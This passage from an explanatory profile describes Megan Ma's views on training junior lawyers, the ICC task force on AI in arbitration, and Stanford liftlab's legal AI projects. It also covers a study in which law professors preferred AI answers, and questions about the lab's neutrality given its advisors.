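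Her argument starts with how American lawyers learn. They go straight from law school and the bar exam into practice, whereas in Canada, where she comes from, new lawyers first spend a year shadowing an experienced one. American firms have relied on repetition, assuming that juniors who work through enough contracts will eventually see what a senior lawyer sees. Ma told Eudia that clients now object to paying for juniors to learn on their cases, and that some partners who are paid only if they win only let juniors watch.

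AI could remove much of the practice that junior lawyers still get. Ma told Legal Talk Network that at law firms that had introduced large legal AI tools worldwide, some first-year associates relied on them so heavily that they had never worked through a contract by hand. They could click a button without learning what to look for in a template. She thinks firms need another way to teach the reasoning behind this work, though she doesn't want to preserve drudgery for its own sake. In response, her group built simulations in which juniors practise negotiating and questioning clients.

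Steve Poor, who interviewed her for Seyfarth, was less attached to the old system. He said routine work had only ever been a proxy for training, and not a very good one. Law360's *Lawyer AI Personas Are Coming To Law Firms* lists Seyfarth among those working with CodeX on AI versions of experienced lawyers, so his firm has an interest in the alternative.

The evidence supports Ma's premise better than her prediction. According to Thomson Reuters' *Generative AI balancing innovation with human oversight*, most legal AI tools focus on work that junior lawyers and paralegals used to do, including legal research, first drafts and document review. Thomson Reuters sells such tools, so it should know the market. But Emily Kapur, a partner at the law firm Quinn Emanuel, told Stanford Law School that AI gives juniors a chance to learn faster. *The rise of the legal engineer* (Krajelis, 2026) also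 describes legal engineering as a new career for lawyers as AI changes the industry.

Ma's account of associates who depend on AI is second-hand, and Kapur's is one partner's opinion. A better test would be to give the same contract to associates trained with AI and associates trained without it, then ask both groups to find the problems without help.

### The ICC task force

Ma also co-chairs the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence in Dispute Resolution at the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organisation whose services include arbitration, in which a private tribunal decides a dispute instead of a court. The other co-chairs are Greg Falkof of the law firm Mishcon de Reya and Emily Hay of ArbBoutique. Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* dates the task force to 2025.

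The ICC's Commission on Arbitration and ADR (alternative dispute resolution, which includes mediation) says its remit is to offer practical guidance to arbitrators and parties and lead discussion of new uses of AI, while protecting the fundamental principles of international dispute resolution. That description doesn't mention supervisory agents or the training of junior lawyers, and Ma's views on those subjects are her own, not the task force's.

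The ICC's 2026 arbitration rules contain no express provision on AI. In *AI in Arbitration* (2026), the law firm CMS interprets this as a preference for targeted guidance over a fixed rule while the technology is changing quickly.

By the end of July 2026, the task force had launched a survey on how arbitrators, lawyers and institutions use AI and what worries them about it. CMS expects the answers to inform any guidance on when people must disclose their use of AI, what standards AI-generated evidence should meet, and how far tribunals may rely on AI to decide cases.

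The law firm White & Case and Queen Mary University of London had earlier surveyed 2,402 people involved in arbitration. Nine in ten expected to use AI for research, data analysis and document review, according to the legal news site Legal Futures. Saving time was the most common motive, at 54%, and the main obstacles included fears about errors, bias and confidentiality. The ICC survey covers current practice, so it may show how many of them went ahead.

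## What is liftlab, and what has it produced?

Liftlab, which Stanford launched in September 2025, builds AI tools for lawyers and studies how well such tools work. Nyarko, its faculty director, is a contract law scholar who taught himself programming and large-scale data analysis during his doctorate at Berkeley. He and Ma put together a small team of lawyers, computer scientists and linguists.

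### Who founded it?

Ma announced on LinkedIn in April 2025 that she would be the new lab's co-founder and executive director, according to Law360's *Stanford Names Director Of New Legal Innovation Lab*. On the Seyfarth podcast, Steve Poor also credits her with co-founding it. Stanford's launch announcement names Nyarko and Ma as the lab's leaders but doesn't call either of them a founder. None of these accounts says who first proposed the lab.

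Some of liftlab's work predates it and came through Ma. In 2022 she appeared on a CodeX panel with Hugh Carlson, chief executive of the arbitration law firm Three Crowns, and they began sketching ideas for a tool to train junior lawyers. Martinson (2025) reported in *Three Crowns, Stanford's CodeX Build Trial Training Tool* that by February 2025 the firm and CodeX were building a platform for practising cross-examination. This is evidently the simulator liftlab now calls Atelier.

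### Better, cheaper or both?

At the launch, Stanford Law School said the lab would explore how AI could make legal services better, faster, cheaper and more widely accessible. Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford Launches Liftlab For Legal AI Research* welcomed the lab but pointed out that these aims aren't really separate. Most people can't afford more than the most basic legal help, so wider access requires lower cost. The lab's mission statement reflects this by promising both to reduce the cost of legal services and to raise their quality.

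But a law firm that saves money by using AI may not charge its clients less. Suppose a firm charges $300 an hour, and AI cuts the work on a tenancy dispute from ten hours to four. If the firm passes on the whole saving, the bill falls from $3,000 to $1,200. If it switches to a fixed fee of $3,000, a tenant with $1,500 still can't afford it.

Liftlab plans to study part of this problem with Stanford's Rhode Center on the Legal Profession, in a project called Future of the Law Firm. The project will look at what happens when outside investment and AI enter legal services together. David Freeman Engstrom, who co-directs the center, told Stanford Law School that one open question is whether the haves or the have-nots will benefit most.

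### Its place in the law school

The Stanford Law AI Initiative, which includes liftlab, also supports the law school's dealings with lawyers, companies and government. Nyarko co-chairs it with Nathaniel Persily, another law professor. The Initiative also supports CodeX, which is separate from liftlab.

The law school also has the Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), which works with government agencies, and the Legal Design Lab, which builds tools for legal aid lawyers. Liftlab concentrates on private-sector legal services, although its assistant for an immigration clinic is an exception.

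In September 2026, the Initiative also announced a programme in legal engineering with the law school's executive education department. Stanford Law School's *The Rise of Legal Engineering* describes the programme as preparing legal leaders to build, govern and implement AI.

### Four areas of work

The lab divides its research into evaluation, better legal services, legal education, and new methods of legal analysis.

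Evaluation includes finding ways to measure qualities such as how thorough an analysis is or how creative an argument is. The lab also wants to test lawyers and AI together, because a model with a high benchmark score may not be much use in practice. For example, a model might find most of the risky contracts at a company a client wants to buy, but save no time if lawyers still have to read every contract.

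In its work on legal services, the lab hopes AI will go beyond automating junior lawyers' tasks and help experts find patterns in document collections too large for anyone to read. Its education research covers ways for students and young lawyers to practise, which Ma considers urgent as AI takes over routine work. Its research on methods includes examining the internal workings of language models to find and reduce bias.

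### The main projects

By April 2026, the lab had some projects launched, some in user testing and others in development, according to Stanford Report (2026). The public evidence on the five main ones is uneven:

| Project | Known status | Is Ma named on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract drafting tool | In development at the launch, with no test results announced | No |
| Models of experienced lawyers | Research under way | Yes, she runs sessions with the lawyers |
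| Training simulations | Built, with law firms testing some tools by April 2026 | Yes, she helped to start the work with Three Crowns |
| Simulated teams of agents | In development at the launch and still exploratory in 2026 | No |
| Voice assistant for the Immigrants' Rights Clinic | Under construction at the launch, with its later status unclear | No |

A "no" doesn't mean that Ma had no part in a project. As executive director, she may well have worked on projects that Stanford describes without naming anyone.

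**The contract drafting tool** uses past lawsuits to warn lawyers about risky wording. The lab is developing it with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. AI searches thousands of court opinions for the causes of disputes over what a contract meant, such as vague language, and the tool applies the findings to new drafts. For example, a lawyer who writes "any document specified in the schedule" might learn that similar wording has led to litigation, and change it to "every document".

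If the tool only counted lawsuits, its warnings would be misleading. Suppose one phrase appears in 100,000 contracts and causes 50 lawsuits, while another appears in 1,000 contracts and causes 10. The first has caused more lawsuits, but the second is 20 times as likely to cause one. The tool therefore also needs data on how common each phrase is in contracts that never reached a court. Even a risky phrase may be worth keeping, because parties sometimes choose vague words on purpose, as Ma and Wilson observed that legislators do.

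**The models of experienced lawyers**, which the lab calls legal personas, have to account for the kind of disagreement that Nyarko and Ma found among the 12 contract reviewers in their study. Nyarko concludes from the study that a tool for writing contracts can't rely on one agreed idea of quality, whereas a spam filter more or less can. The tool's designers have to decide how far to combine many lawyers' knowledge and how far to tailor the tool to one lawyer.

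The personas project takes the second approach. Ma holds an intensive session with each lawyer, which she calls "downloading their brains". Esmie Hurd, a research fellow at liftlab, leads the modelling. *From Preferences to Personas*, a talk outline by Hurd and Jun, describes how they start with records of negotiations and of lawyers' choices between two options. From these they extract the features that distinguish one lawyer from another, and use them to steer a language model. They then test whether the personalised model predicts a lawyer's preferences and negotiating behaviour better than an ordinary one.

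For example, if a partner repeatedly picks the shorter of two clauses but insists on a long one whenever liability is at stake, the partner's profile would include both habits. The test is whether the model can predict which of two unseen clauses the partner would choose. The outline gives no results.

Such choices are still products of legal work, and Ma criticized legal AI because those products don't reveal a lawyer's reasons. Her sessions may supply some of those reasons. A model that predicts a partner accurately will also reproduce the partner's mistakes, so a firm using one to train juniors would need an independent check on its advice.

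**The training simulations** are the furthest along. Ma compares one to a flight simulator because it takes students or new lawyers through legal processes before they handle them for real clients. The lab's main example was DealMentor in 2025 and, by June 2026, Atelier, the cross-examination simulator. Atelier was recognized at the *Financial Times* awards for legal innovation in December 2025.

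Carlson said that Three Crowns had seen a "tsunami" of legal technology by 2023 and 2024 but couldn't find tools for training associates. The lab and the firm used open-source code and publicly available data, so they can offer the results to law schools. Stanford reports positive feedback from the law firms testing its tools, but neither the feedback nor the award shows whether people who practise with Atelier become better at questioning a real witness.

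**The simulated teams of agents** are meant to model how lawyers work together and make decisions. In a simple version, one AI agent might play a partner, another an associate and a third the client. A law firm could use the simulation to test whether removing one stage of review lets more errors reach the client. The result would be useful only if the agents made roughly the same mistakes as the firm's lawyers. Ashley Jun, a Stanford engineering student and Hurd's co-presenter, leads the development of related tools for simulating legal workflows.

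**The voice assistant** is for people seeking help from the Immigrants' Rights Clinic, part of the law school's Mills Legal Clinic. A caller would phone or text a dedicated number and answer screening questions in their preferred language, which would leave the clinic's lawyers more time for legal work. But if the assistant misunderstood the date of a deportation hearing, the clinic might call back too late. Stanford said at the launch that the lab was building the assistant, but the lab's list of highlighted projects in June 2026 didn't include it.

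The lab also lists research on racial bias. In "Breaking Down Bias", Nyarko and his co-authors identified artificial neurons that contributed to biased behaviour in a language model and switched them off. This reduced the bias, but which neurons were relevant depended heavily on context, so a fix for one use of a model might not work for another. They concluded that there are limits to how far the law can hold a model's developer responsible for harmful output.

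### Why did law professors prefer AI answers?

The most detailed published result from liftlab's researchers is a study in which law professors preferred AI answers to their colleagues' in 75% of blind comparisons. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 professors from 14 American law schools who all taught contract law from the same textbook. Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* describes Nyarko as the study's leader and first author Alejandro Salinas as a liftlab researcher. Megan Ma isn't an author; the "Ma" on the paper is Sibo Ma, who is also at Stanford.

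The professors submitted questions that first-year students might ask after class, and the researchers selected 40. Ten were about cases or statutes, ten about legal doctrines, ten about invented situations and ten about policy. In one question, somebody promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz, then shouts "I REVOKE!" through a bullhorn when the swimmers are halfway there. The student asks whether the winner can claim the prize.

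Each professor answered ten questions written by colleagues, spending no more than about three minutes on each and avoiding research where possible. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 40 questions at a similar length, as did Google's NotebookLM, which could consult the textbook. From pairs of anonymous answers, the professors then chose the one in each pair they would rather give a student.

Some pairs consisted of two AI answers. In the pairs that compared an AI answer with a professor's, the AI's lead was similar for all four kinds of question, and every judge preferred the AI answers overall. Individual professors won between 3% and 51% of their comparisons with the two systems. Judges marked 3.5% of the AI answers and 12% of the professors' answers as harmful to learning.

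Longer answers tended to win, but length and other measurable features of style explained only part of the AI's lead. Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors were applying a shared professional standard, since they agreed with one another more than a common preference for AI would explain. The evidence for this looks stronger for the policy questions than for the invented situations. Two professors who each independently chose the AI answer 75% of the time would agree on 62.5% of pairs (0.75² + 0.25²). In comparisons between Gemini and the professors, actual agreement was about 77% on policy questions and about 65% on the invented situations.

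The sample was small and not very representative. The researchers invited 60 professors, and the 16 who took part were more likely than the full group to teach at one of the 14 top-ranked schools. They appear to be co-authors of the paper, which lists 16 authors from outside Stanford, at 14 different schools. The professors didn't know who had written each answer, but they knew what the study was testing and may sometimes have recognised an AI's style.

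The time limit also put the professors at a disadvantage. It was realistic for a busy period after class, but the result doesn't show that AI would beat a professor who had an afternoon to prepare. The study didn't measure whether students learned more from the AI answers. A professor can ask what a student has misunderstood, but this test allowed only one short reply.

Wally Boston's *The Uncomfortable Lesson of "Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers"* adds that relying on answers most professors like may make legal education too uniform, because some of the best teaching challenges the usual view. Nyarko said he wasn't advocating "wholesale adoption of AI tutors", though he thought the results also counted against blanket scepticism.

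The professors judged in August 2025, so the two Google systems are now old. To compare newer ones, the researchers used another AI model, Llama-4 Maverick, as the judge. It matched the professors' majority view about as often as the most typical professor did. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first, and every AI system did better on average than the human instructors. The main result therefore probably did not depend on something peculiar to Google's models, although an AI judge may have similar preferences to other models.

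### Is liftlab a neutral place to test legal AI?

Ma said at the launch that many law firms wanted to experiment with AI but lacked the time or infrastructure to test it rigorously. Liftlab would offer them a "research-backed, neutral space" to find out what works. Yet its founding advisors include Harvey, which sells legal AI, and the law firms Cleary Gottlieb, Davis Wright Tremaine and Vorys. Law360's *Stanford Tech Lab Partners With Cleary, Davis Wright, Vorys* describes the advisors as founding members of an advisory board.

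Harvey has an interest in how researchers judge its products. Under a separate partnership that began in August 2025, it provides software to students and faculty at Stanford and five other universities, Law360 reported. Cleary Gottlieb also has an interest, because it bought a legal AI company and now helps clients use the technology. Stanford describes the firm as an early supporter of liftlab but does not say whether that support included money.

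The lab answers that an independent academic mission guides its work and that its partners keep it in touch with legal practice. Nyarko argues that university researchers have different incentives from companies because academic integrity is their most valuable asset. He also wants the people who use these tools to help evaluate them. That is a good reason to work with law firms, which can supply experienced lawyers and realistic tasks, but a weaker reason to have a vendor as an advisor, since researchers could test Harvey's software without giving the company that role.

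Stanford's launch announcement and the lab's page don't list who funds liftlab or how much each advisor contributes. They also don't include any rules on conflicts of interest, or on whether an advisor can see results early or delay their publication. Such rules may exist, but a law firm deciding whether to trust one of the lab's evaluations can't check them there.

The professors' study is modest evidence of independence. The researchers published an AI-judged ranking in which a commercial tutoring product did worse than the ordinary Gemini model it was built on. But they didn't name the product, and they didn't test Harvey. Comparing Harvey with its competitors would be a much better test, especially if the lab committed in advance to publishing the results.

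Advisors could also influence which questions the lab studies, even without changing any results. A law firm has more reason to ask how AI can improve its associates' work than whether clients could manage without the firm. The planned project with the Rhode Center may help, as it will examine new ways of organising legal services.

The lab's role as a developer creates another conflict of interest. Although it can compare other people's products neutrally, it built Atelier with Three Crowns and can't be neutral about it. Someone outside both organisations should test whether Atelier improves cross-examination, and Atelier's use of open-source code and public data should make that easier.
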